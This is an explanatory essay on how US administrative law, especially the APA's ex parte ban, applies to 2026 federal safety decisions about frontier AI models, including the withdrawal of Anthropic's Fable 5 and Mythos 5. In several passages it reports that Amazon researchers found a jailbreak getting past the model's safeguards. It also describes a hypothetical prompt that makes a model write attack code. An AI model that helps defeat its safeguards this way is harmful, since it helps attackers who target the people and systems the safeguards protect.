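# Keeping AI safety decisions on the record and free of undisclosed lobbying

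## Safety decisions about frontier models and the people who try to influence them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Before such a model is released, and sometimes afterwards, somebody has to decide whether its risks are low enough for release, whether to restrict who may use it, or whether to withdraw it. Such a decision is a safety determination, and its decision-makers are the people who make it or advise on it. Developers, their rivals, investors, customers and campaign groups often want a particular outcome. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets general rules for how federal agencies make decisions, and part of it covers what outsiders may say to officials in private.

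### Who makes a safety determination

No single American body makes all the safety decisions about frontier models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns one of them to the director of the National Security Agency, who determines when a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The director does this after consulting two White House officials (the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser) and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not impose mandatory licensing.

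Two Commerce Department units matter here. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before and after release under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Its results can inform a determination but are not determinations themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and has far more direct power. On June 12, 2026, the department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export license for a named item. The letter barred foreign nationals from two models, and Anthropic responded by cutting off every user, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A determination can also take the softer form of a request. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first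 release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from an advocacy group critical of the administration.

State legislatures can pass laws that bind AI companies, and state attorneys general can sue to enforce them. It is unclear how much of that authority will last, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, described by the law firm Pillsbury (2026), would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Company boards and safety committees also make release decisions, which the laws described below mostly do not cover.

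### Ex parte communication

"Ex parte" is Latin for "from one side". An ex parte communication is a contact about the merits of a pending decision, made off the public record and without notice to the other parties.

Courts are a familiar example of decision makers whom people try to influence. If a landlord is suing a tenant over unpaid rent, and the landlord's lawyer runs into the judge at lunch and mentions that the tenant has cheated landlords before, the tenant is not there to dispute this. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rule 2.9 Ex parte communications* (2015) bars a judge from starting, allowing or considering such a conversation. The lawyer may still call the judge about scheduling or in an emergency, as long as they don't discuss the substance of the case. A comment in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's version of the rule extends the ban to law teachers and other people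 who have no part in the proceeding.

Suppose a company has applied to an agency for a license that a statute allows only after a hearing on the record. A week before the decision, a competitor's chief executive phones one of the agency's commissioners to say that the applicant's safety tests are worthless. Section 557(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (Office of the Federal Register) forbids that call. If the commissioner takes it anyway, he or she must put a memorandum of what the caller said on the public record. The executive could lawfully have asked when the decision was due, because the definition of "ex parte communication" in the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) excludes requests for status reports.

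### Two distinctions in the Administrative Procedure Act

The ban in the license example depends on the kind of proceeding, and the APA sorts proceedings in two ways.

An agency engages in rulemaking when it makes a general rule for the future. It engages in adjudication when it decides about a particular party, which includes granting, refusing or withdrawing a license. Harrington and Sheffner (2021), in *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, a primer for Congress, illustrate the difference with two tax cases from Denver that are older than the APA. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the city could not charge a special tax to the residents of one district without giving them an oral hearing. Seven years later it let two state boards raise the taxable value of all property in Denver with no hearing at all. The first decision affected a few people, each on individual grounds, while the second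 affected everyone. The distinction is not always this clear, and a federal appeals court once treated a regulation that applied to a single company as rulemaking because many other people had an interest in the result.

Agency proceedings are also either formal or informal. A proceeding is formal if a statute requires the agency to decide "on the record" after a hearing, and informal otherwise. Formal rulemaking is rare. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the Supreme Court has interpreted the statutory language that requires it very narrowly. Formal adjudication is more common but concentrated in a few agencies. Harrington and Sheffner report that the government employed 1,931 administrative law judges to preside over such hearings in March 2017, and that 1,655 of them worked for the Social Security Administration.

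The table gives the APA's defaults, but other statutes and an agency's own rules can add to them. "Separation of functions" means that people who investigate or argue a case may not decide it or privately advise those who do.

| Proceeding | How outsiders take part | Private contact on the merits | Basis of the decision | Separation of functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rulemaking | Hearing with evidence, rebuttal and necessary cross-examination | Forbidden | Hearing record only | Not required |
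| Informal rulemaking | Published notice, then written comments | No APA ban | Comments and other material; agency publishes a short statement of its reasons | Not required |
| Formal adjudication | Hearing with evidence, rebuttal and necessary cross-examination | Forbidden | Hearing record only | Required, except for first-time licenses, some utility cases and the agency's heads |
| Informal adjudication | Right to appear; brief reasons for a denial; no general right to rebut evidence | No APA ban | No exclusive hearing record | Not required |

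Courts can normally review the result in all four cases. In an informal adjudication, that review provides much of the check on the agency, because the APA requires so little of the agency beforehand. Harrington and Sheffner cite a case in which an airline had no right to respond to a consultant's unfavorable report before the agency set its fees.

A general threshold for dangerous models looks like a rule, and a decision to restrict one named model looks like an adjudication, but neither would automatically get even the protections in the table. The U.S. Code exempts military and foreign affairs functions from the rulemaking requirements, and the government could argue that this exemption covers a classified threshold set by the National Security Agency. The formal adjudication section, in the National Archives text, has the same exemption and another for decisions that "rest solely on inspections,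 tests, or elections". A determination based only on a model's test scores might therefore be exempt from that section. Congress has also exempted export-control functions from most of the APA, and that exemption covers the letter to Anthropic.

The docket is the public file of a proceeding, with its notices, comments, evidence and records of contacts. The administrative record is the material before the agency when it made its decision, and a court judges the decision on that material. The two overlap, but a memo can influence an official without being placed in the docket. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal agency records, subject to nine exemptions. It covers only records that exist, so if nobody made a note of a phone call, there is nothing to request.

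### The harms of undisclosed contact

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, gives the fullest short account of what can go wrong with private contact with officials. Its Recommendation 2014-4 deals with informal rulemaking, where it thinks such contact is often useful. The dangers it lists seem greater when the decision concerns one company's product, since a particular party then stands to lose.

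One danger is that people who are not in a meeting cannot respond to what is said there. Officials do not have time to meet everyone who asks, and some groups have better access than others. For example, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that details of the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models emerged after a meeting with top technology companies on August 4, 2026. The White House had still not published the framework the following month, and Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The plan was to exempt lower-cost open models, so those developers may have lost nothing. But they had no way to check which models the exemption covered, or to argue that it should cover different ones.

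Untested claims can also influence the decision. Suppose a caller tells an official that a model will help a novice break into a hospital's network. At a formal hearing, the developer could ask which version the caller tested, with what prompts and tools, and how often the attack worked. In a private call, the official hears only one account and may not know to ask these questions. Frontier models already raise this concern. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributed the June action against Anthropic to a report, apparently from Amazon, of a way around the model's safeguards, rather than to formal testing.

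Finally, undisclosed contact hides the real reasons for a decision from courts and the public. A judge who reviews a decision on the agency's file will miss whatever the agency left out. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter to Anthropic cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses but did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. Outsiders could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later, and although they can check its legal citations, it is much harder for them to find out what persuaded the officials.

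ACUS adds that the possibility of hidden influence undermines confidence even if nothing improper happened. That seems right, though the recommendation rests on agencies' experience and legal reasoning, and does not estimate how often private contact has changed an outcome.

### Legitimate reasons for private contact

A ban on all private contact would have real costs, and four reasons for allowing some of it apply with particular force to AI.

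To examine an unreleased model, a government needs details of its design, training data and safeguards that the developer keeps as trade secrets. Executive Order 14409 therefore provides for confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms when a developer gives the government access. Few companies would volunteer for a review that made these details public.

Publishing a model's security flaws, however, could hurt people other than the company. Working instructions for defeating its safeguards are as useful to an attacker as to the officials who must judge the risk. Even storing such information inside government carries some danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

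ACUS found that face-to-face meetings can be franker and more interactive than written comments, and that some people in sensitive fields will share essential information only in private. An engineer who doubts the company's test results will probably say so more readily in a meeting than in a filing that the company's lawyers have edited.

The last reason is speed. If someone discovers that a model already in use can do serious damage, officials should hear about it that day. Procedural law generally allows for urgency. Judges may take emergency calls on non-substantive matters, and an agency may skip notice and comment on a rule when it finds good cause and explains it.

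Some of these reasons justify more secrecy than others. A trade secret or an unpatched flaw is a reason to withhold particular details, perhaps for a limited time, but seldom a reason to hide that a meeting took place, who attended or what outcome the visitors wanted. When a decision is urgent, people may need to talk before writing anything down, but they can write the note the next morning. Candor is the hardest to reconcile with disclosure, because some people will speak freely only if nobody learns that they spoke.

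### Lobbying, technical consultation and safety warnings

Officials cannot easily sort the people who contact them into lobbyists, experts and people raising an alarm, and apply a different rule to each. Lobbying is an attempt to move a decision toward an outcome that the speaker or the speaker's client wants. For example, some industry officials lobbied over the review period in Executive Order 14409. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that an earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access and that these officials pushed for 14. The signed order allows up to 30. Technical consultation gives officials facts or expertise they need to understand the question, usually because they asked. A safety warning tells them about a danger that they may not know of and may have to act on.

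Handling safety information separately has some precedent. *Restricted Communications at the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an article in the *Administrative Law Review*, has a separate heading for communications about generic public health and safety issues that are not tied to a contested case. Separate handling works when the danger is generic, such as a defect in a type of valve that many plants use. But a warning about one company's model, made while officials are deciding what to do about that model, bears directly on the merits of their decision.

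Suppose the head of security at an AI company phones a Commerce Department official whose office is reviewing a competitor's new model. She says her team has found a prompt that makes the model write working attack code. When the official asks how reliable the method is, she says it worked in 14 of 20 attempts and describes the set-up. She then says the department should hold the model back until the competitor fixes the problem, and mentions that her own company's model, due out next month, blocks the same prompt.

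The call began as a warning, became a consultation when the official asked a question, and ended as lobbying. The caller may have been sincere throughout, and her commercial interest does not make the flaw any less real. An official who refused the call for fear of being lobbied would have missed the flaw, but keeping the call secret would have let a competitor argue for a delay that the developer had no chance to oppose. The prompt should stay out of any public file, though the developer needs enough detail to reproduce or dispute the result. The request to hold the model back contains nothing secret, so it can be made public.

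The APA does not divide the call this way. It defines an ex parte communication by whether the contact was on the public record and whether the other parties had notice, and it exempts only status requests. In a formal proceeding, the whole call, including the warning, would break the ban, and the official would have to put its substance on the public record. In an informal proceeding, the APA's contact rules would not apply to any of it.

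## The federal reviews of frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the federal government postponed an executive order on frontier models, forced two models off the market, and wrote a framework for reviewing others before release. Companies privately contacted officials about all three. Most public accounts of the contacts rely on unnamed sources, some of them close to one of the parties.

### The postponed executive order

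President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on Thursday, May 21. The draft would have let developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing while executives he had invited were on their way to Washington, according to Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

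Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, Trump spoke with Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's chief executive Elon Musk and the venture capitalist David Sacks, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Meta and xAI both develop advanced models. Sacks had been the White House's AI adviser until late March. Kahn writes that Sacks still attended official briefings on the order that week, where he reportedly said he would not oppose the testing plan. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, Sacks later told Trump that voluntary vetting would in practice be a licensing regime, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. It is less clear what Musk and Zuckerberg said.

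Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. It is unclear how much the calls mattered. Unnamed sources told the news site Semafor that the three men persuaded the White House to call off the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. One of Axios' sources put more weight on Trump's own views, saying he "just hates regulation". Kahn reports that two other developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated their support for the order.

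Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. It cut the review period to 30 days, but nobody has shown that the May calls caused the cut. The industry had lobbied for a 14-day period, and one of Axios' sources mentioned a worry that a 90-day period might prevent companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

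Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, a general-use version of its Mythos model with safeguards meant to stop people from using the model's hacking capabilities in attacks. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned release and that the government did not object. The think tank CEPA states that the United States and Britain both reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

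Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next, based on conversations with two people familiar with Amazon. By this account, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and he did that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. These sources presumably gave Amazon's side of the story, and the call may have sounded different to Bessent.

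The government acted the next day. Many accounts mention a 90-minute deadline, but they disagree about what it applied to. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed by a nonprofit that is suing for records, alleges that a Commerce Department directive led to the worldwide suspension of both models "within ninety minutes". News reports give a longer sequence:

- At 1 p.m. Eastern Time, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. This comes from an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.
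- At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis by a law professor.
- By about 10 p.m., both models were offline.

The 90 minutes therefore seem to have started with the phone call. They ran out at about 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived, and Anthropic kept the models running until the evening. The complaint appears to describe the call and the letter as a single event.

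The accounts also conflict about Friday morning. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that before the warning, there was no sign that the government considered the export of Fable a national security threat. Both could be true if the morning's conversations were about the jailbreak and nobody mentioned export controls.

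The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. Its technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 18 Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and develop a shared way to judge when a jailbreak is dangerous.

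Anthropic first regained permission to offer Mythos 5 to "trusted partners", whose names and selection criteria are not public. Protect Democracy reports that BIS lifted all the controls on June 30. The models had been unavailable to the public for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). S&P Global (2026) called the outcome a partial reversal, which may refer to the earlier permission for trusted partners.

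### Explanations of the June decision

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing, S&P Global reported on July 17. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the function of another part of the Commerce Department, CAISI. He said the letter had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not need their approval to send an "is informed" letter.

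Kessler's account has some support. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

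That history could explain why officials distrusted Anthropic, but not why they acted on June 12. Axios reported that calls from Amazon and at least five other companies on Thursday evening and Friday morning led to the shutdown. Most likely, the agencies already wanted controls and the calls determined the timing. A published evaluation of Fable 5 from before the letter would be good evidence for Kessler's version, but the government has reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, so outsiders may never be able to check.

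Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), it said that the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic also said that the flaws found this way were minor and already publicly known, and that other companies' models could find them too. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She had read Amazon's report because Anthropic gave it to her, so she was not neutral, but she is one of the few people to have commented on its contents under her own name.

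Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". It said the letter did not meet that standard.

Officials and their allies thought the flaw was far more serious. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. The two sides disagreed about technical facts they could have tested together, for example by running Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and its competitors. Anthropic made its case to officials by phone that Friday, but there is no public sign that anyone ran such a comparison before the letter went out.

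Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, supplied it with computing power, and was one of the first companies to receive Mythos. A shutdown would hurt Amazon's investment, which is some reason to take its warning seriously. Amazon's spokesperson said that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow.

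Far less is known about the other callers. Axios did not name the five companies, which might have been customers worried about their networks, competitors who stood to gain from the shutdown, or a mix of both. Officials presumably knew who was calling, but Anthropic could not point out any interest the callers had if it did not know about it.

### The unpublished review framework

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for identifying covered frontier models and a voluntary framework for early access to them, including the choice of trusted partners. Axios pointed out in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the order does not classify the framework.

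The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to the blog Data Privacy + Security Insider. On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline, but would not say what was in it. According to the complaint, an official explained that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

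Officials presented the final text to selected companies at a meeting in early August. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* on the framework's lack of incident reporting, so even the companies that attended have been working largely from memory. Axios' earlier *Scoop* (2026) on the framework's contents reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". One source said the definition amounts to the government telling companies that they know when they are making a frontier model. Companies also did not know how to start a review or who in government would conduct it.

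The three companies edited a text that their smaller competitors, outside evaluators and customers have never seen. For an ordinary rule, an agency would publish the draft for comment after consulting companies privately.

The framework is voluntary, but companies have reason to worry about declining. When a House member asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that ignored the order's process, and that companies now knew this. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without any public order.

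### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy filed FOIA requests with ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, BIS and the Treasury. It asked for the framework's text, the participants and the legal basis. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the same executive order called for. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) states that three weeks later no agency had produced a record. ONCD had answered only that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked the court to order the agencies to release the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30.

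The parties struck an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and on September 15 they told the court that the request now covered four narrow categories. On October 30, ONCD answered for all four agencies. They had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages, and they withheld every page. The letter came with a *Vaughn* index, a list that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes it:

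| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information, and Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy, and the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 5 covers privileged material, which here means presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.

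The case for withholding looks weakest for the framework itself. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, yet a White House official had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or may argue that the official was wrong. Exemption 5 is meant for the government's internal papers, so it is hard to apply to a finished document that officials had shown to companies.

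The government has a better argument for the other records. The draft order involved advice from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which Exemption 5 usually protects. The draft is also dated three days after the canceled signing, so it might show what changed after the calls to Trump. The government says it derived the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. That could justify hiding the customers' names, but it is less obvious why all 46 pages have to stay secret.

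Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed by November 6. Even if Protect Democracy wins everything it asked for, the public will not learn who called officials about Fable 5, because none of the four categories covers records of such contacts.

### Why the Administrative Procedure Act did not apply

The May calls went to the President, but the APA governs agencies. OpenJurist's *5 USC 701* defines an agency, for court review, as "each authority of the Government of the United States", with exceptions such as Congress and the courts, and does not mention the President. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the APA does not cover the President because Congress did not expressly include him. The APA therefore did not require anyone to record what Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks said, or require Trump to publish the draft order for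 comment.

It is less clear whether the framework needed notice and comment. Protect Democracy argues that ONCD is an agency even though it is part of the Executive Office of the President, and courts usually ask whether such an office has authority of its own or only advises the President. Even if ONCD is an agency, the government could argue that a voluntary framework binds nobody and so needs no notice and comment. Courts look at how a policy works in practice as well as its label, so Kessler's remark about the tools at his disposal could help a challenger.

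Under the export-control exemption that Congress enacted in section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, certain sections of the Administrative Procedure Act do not apply to the Fable letter. PolicyRisk's *§4821 Administrative Procedure* reproduces the full list of these sections, and the table shows what each would otherwise provide.

| APA section | What the exemption removes |
|---|---|
| 551 | Definitions, including "rule", "license" and "ex parte communication" |
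| 553 | Published notice and public comment on proposed rules; the right to petition for a rule |
| 554 | Notice, a hearing and separation of functions in formal adjudication |
| 555 | The right to appear with a lawyer; brief reasons when an agency denies a request |
| 556 and 557 | Rules of evidence, a decision based on the hearing record, and the ban on private contact |
| 558 | Limits on sanctions; usually, written notice and a chance to comply before an agency withdraws a license |
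| 559 | The rule that later statutes override the APA only if they do so expressly |
| 701 to 706 | The APA's right to sue, temporary relief during a case, and review for arbitrary or unlawful action |

Some of these losses mattered little in June. Without the exemption, the letter would probably have been an informal adjudication, because it was addressed to one company and no statute required a hearing on the record. The ban on private contact would not have covered Amazon's call anyway. Section 558 might not have helped either, because Anthropic held no license for BIS to withdraw, and that section lets an agency skip the notice when public safety requires it.

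Losing sections 701 to 706 was much more serious. In an ordinary APA case, Anthropic could have asked a judge to decide whether the letter was arbitrary. The Commerce Department would have had to produce the administrative record, including Amazon's report if officials had considered it, and defend the decision on that record. The judge could also have suspended the letter while the case was pending. Under section 4821(a), the department did not have to compile a record for a court.

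The exemption has two exceptions. One concerns rules against foreign boycotts. The other requires BIS to offer a formal hearing under sections 554 to 557, with the ban on private contact in force, before it can fine a company for breaking export rules. Anthropic would therefore have had more procedural protection if it had defied the letter and BIS had tried to fine it. The exemption does not cover FOIA, which is section 552, so Protect Democracy could include BIS in its suit.

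Congress presumably wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous shipment quickly and without revealing what it knew. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the Commerce Department has fairly regularly used "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. A typical letter requires a license for sales to particular foreign buyers, while the Anthropic letter covered every foreign national and in practice took a product away from Americans too.

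### Legal claims still open to a company

A company can still argue that BIS acted beyond its legal powers (*ultra vires*), but the courts have made such claims very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, a Chinese textile company challenged the Commerce Department's decision to bar it from receiving American exports. Katsas (2022), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company had to show that the department plainly violated a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute, and that it had failed to do so. He quoted an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". An appeals court on the West Coast went further in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, holding that Congress had made the Commerce Department's export-control functions, in effect, unreviewable.

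The main legal criticism of the Fable letter is that using a model over the internet is not an "export". The Harvard Law Review essay bases this argument largely on BIS's own regulations, which treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner as an export. BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release, and a user who types a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code. The argument is good, but it may not succeed in court, because Katsas doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can support an *ultra vires* claim at all.

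Constitutional claims are more promising, because courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred them entirely. A company can ask a court for an order against the responsible officials even where it cannot sue under the APA. Three claims could fit a case like Anthropic's.

Due process is probably the most useful of them for finding out what officials heard in private. The Fifth Amendment generally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes someone's property, although the government can act first in an emergency. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the President had ordered a company to sell wind farms near a naval site. The statute barred review of his decision, but the appeals court in Washington still held that the company was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence. Anthropic could have cited *Ralls* to argue that officials had to show it the unclassified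 part of whatever the other companies had told them. The government would have answered that the threat was urgent, that Anthropic already knew about Amazon's findings, and that its executives spoke with officials on the day of the letter.

A company could also argue that the First Amendment protects a model's code or its answers. Courts have treated published code as speech, but extending this to a commercial service whose code is secret would be new. Retaliation is a separate First Amendment claim that would depend on the government's motive. Anthropic had publicly argued for AI regulation and had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a label it was already challenging in court. After the Fable letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day"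 proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. His statement would help Anthropic, but he did not sign the letter, and the government could cite the National Security Agency's concerns about Mythos as an independent reason.

Finally, a company could claim that the government singled it out for worse treatment than similar companies. Such a claim would be hard to win, since the government needs only a rational reason for the difference, and it has said that Mythos was more capable than other models.

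The only lawsuit over the letter known to have been filed in June came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada. It sued on June 23 and asked a judge to set the letter aside. BIS lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. Anthropic was not a party, and when reporters asked about the suit, it pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". One person familiar with the episode told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." A company that also needs the government's goodwill for its next model has good reason not to sue, whatever its chances in court.

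## When private contact with decision-makers is forbidden

Congress added the APA's general ban on private contact in 1976 through the Government in the Sunshine Act, an open-government law. The ban, now section 557(d) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, is broad where it applies, but it applies to few proceedings, and courts do not automatically cancel a decision when someone violates it.

### The terms of section 557(d)

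The ban covers only formal proceedings, in which a statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing. *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cites the court's earlier suggestion that a required hearing can be enough without the words "on the record" if the proceeding is sufficiently like a trial. A hearing that an agency holds by choice does not trigger the ban. No federal statute appears to require such a formal hearing before the government decides whether a frontier model may be released, so most private contact about that decision is outside the ban.

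When the ban applies, it binds every "interested person outside the agency". The leading opinion on that phrase is *Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization v. Federal Labor Relations Authority* (*PATCO*), decided in 1982 by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies. The opinion quotes a House committee report that defines an interested person as anyone with a greater interest in the case than the general public has. The interest need not be financial, and the person need not be a party. Competitors, public officials and campaign groups count, but a member of the public who makes a casual remark about the case does not. In a hearing on a frontier model, the ban would therefore bind the developer's rivals, its investors and AI safety groups as well as the developer. It also binds anyone who knowingly gets another person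 to make the contact, so a company cannot send a friendly customer in its place.

Inside the agency, the ban covers its heads, the judge who hears the case, and any employee who may reasonably be expected to take part in the decision. A government scientist who will write the technical assessment of a model would be covered. The ban also bars these people from starting the contact, so the scientist could not phone a rival developer to ask what it thought of the test results. Separate rules govern most contact among an agency's own staff.

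Only contact "relevant to the merits" is forbidden. The congressional reports say to read this phrase broadly, so that it covers more than the facts in dispute. An outsider who says that withdrawing a model would be too harsh has addressed the merits, even if everyone agrees on what the model can do. Outsiders may still ask about procedure or, under section 551(14), request a status report. The Senate report warns that a status request can be an indirect attempt to change the outcome, and tells officials to treat doubtful cases as forbidden. If an investor calls to ask when a decision is due and adds that every week of delay costs the company $50 million, the official should probably treat the call as an ex parte communication.

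The agency can choose when the ban begins, but no later than the notice of a hearing. Anyone who learns earlier that the notice is coming is bound from that moment. Private contact before the case opens can therefore fall outside the ban. If the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models had required a formal hearing, Amazon's call to the White House might still have been lawful, because it came the day before the government acted, when there was no proceeding yet.

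The official's duty to put a forbidden contact on the public record covers written messages and all replies, according to the text on the National Archives site. The section sets no deadline for disclosure and no fine for an official who fails to disclose. It also bars agencies from using the ban to withhold information from Congress.

A party that knowingly breaks the ban may face a heavier penalty. The agency can order it to show why it should not lose the case, or suffer some other disadvantage, as a result. This threat works only against parties, because a competitor that has not joined the case has no claim to lose, even if it cares a great deal about the outcome. Agencies can also choose whether to impose the penalty, and the D.C. Circuit concluded from the congressional reports that Congress expected them to dismiss a party's claim only rarely.

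### A dinner during the air traffic controllers' case

On August 3, 1981, more than 70 percent of federal air traffic controllers went on strike, which is illegal for federal employees. The government fired about 11,000 of them, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) filed a charge against their union, PATCO, with the Federal Labor Relations Authority, a three-member agency that rules on disputes between the government and its employees' unions. The Authority had to decide whether PATCO should lose the right to represent the controllers. This was a formal adjudication, so section 557(d) applied.

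On September 21, five days after the Authority had heard oral argument, one of its members, Leon Applewhaite, had dinner with Albert Shanker, the president of the American Federation of Teachers. They were friends from New York. Shanker later admitted that he had arranged the dinner to tell Applewhaite how strongly he felt about the case, but Applewhaite did not know this when he accepted. They talked for an hour and a half, mostly about other things. In the last ten or fifteen minutes, Shanker said that the punishment should be in proportion to the offense, and that taking away a union's recognition was like "killing a union". Applewhaite did not reveal how he would vote, but he said he was worried about being reappointed, and Shanker urged him to ignore personal considerations.

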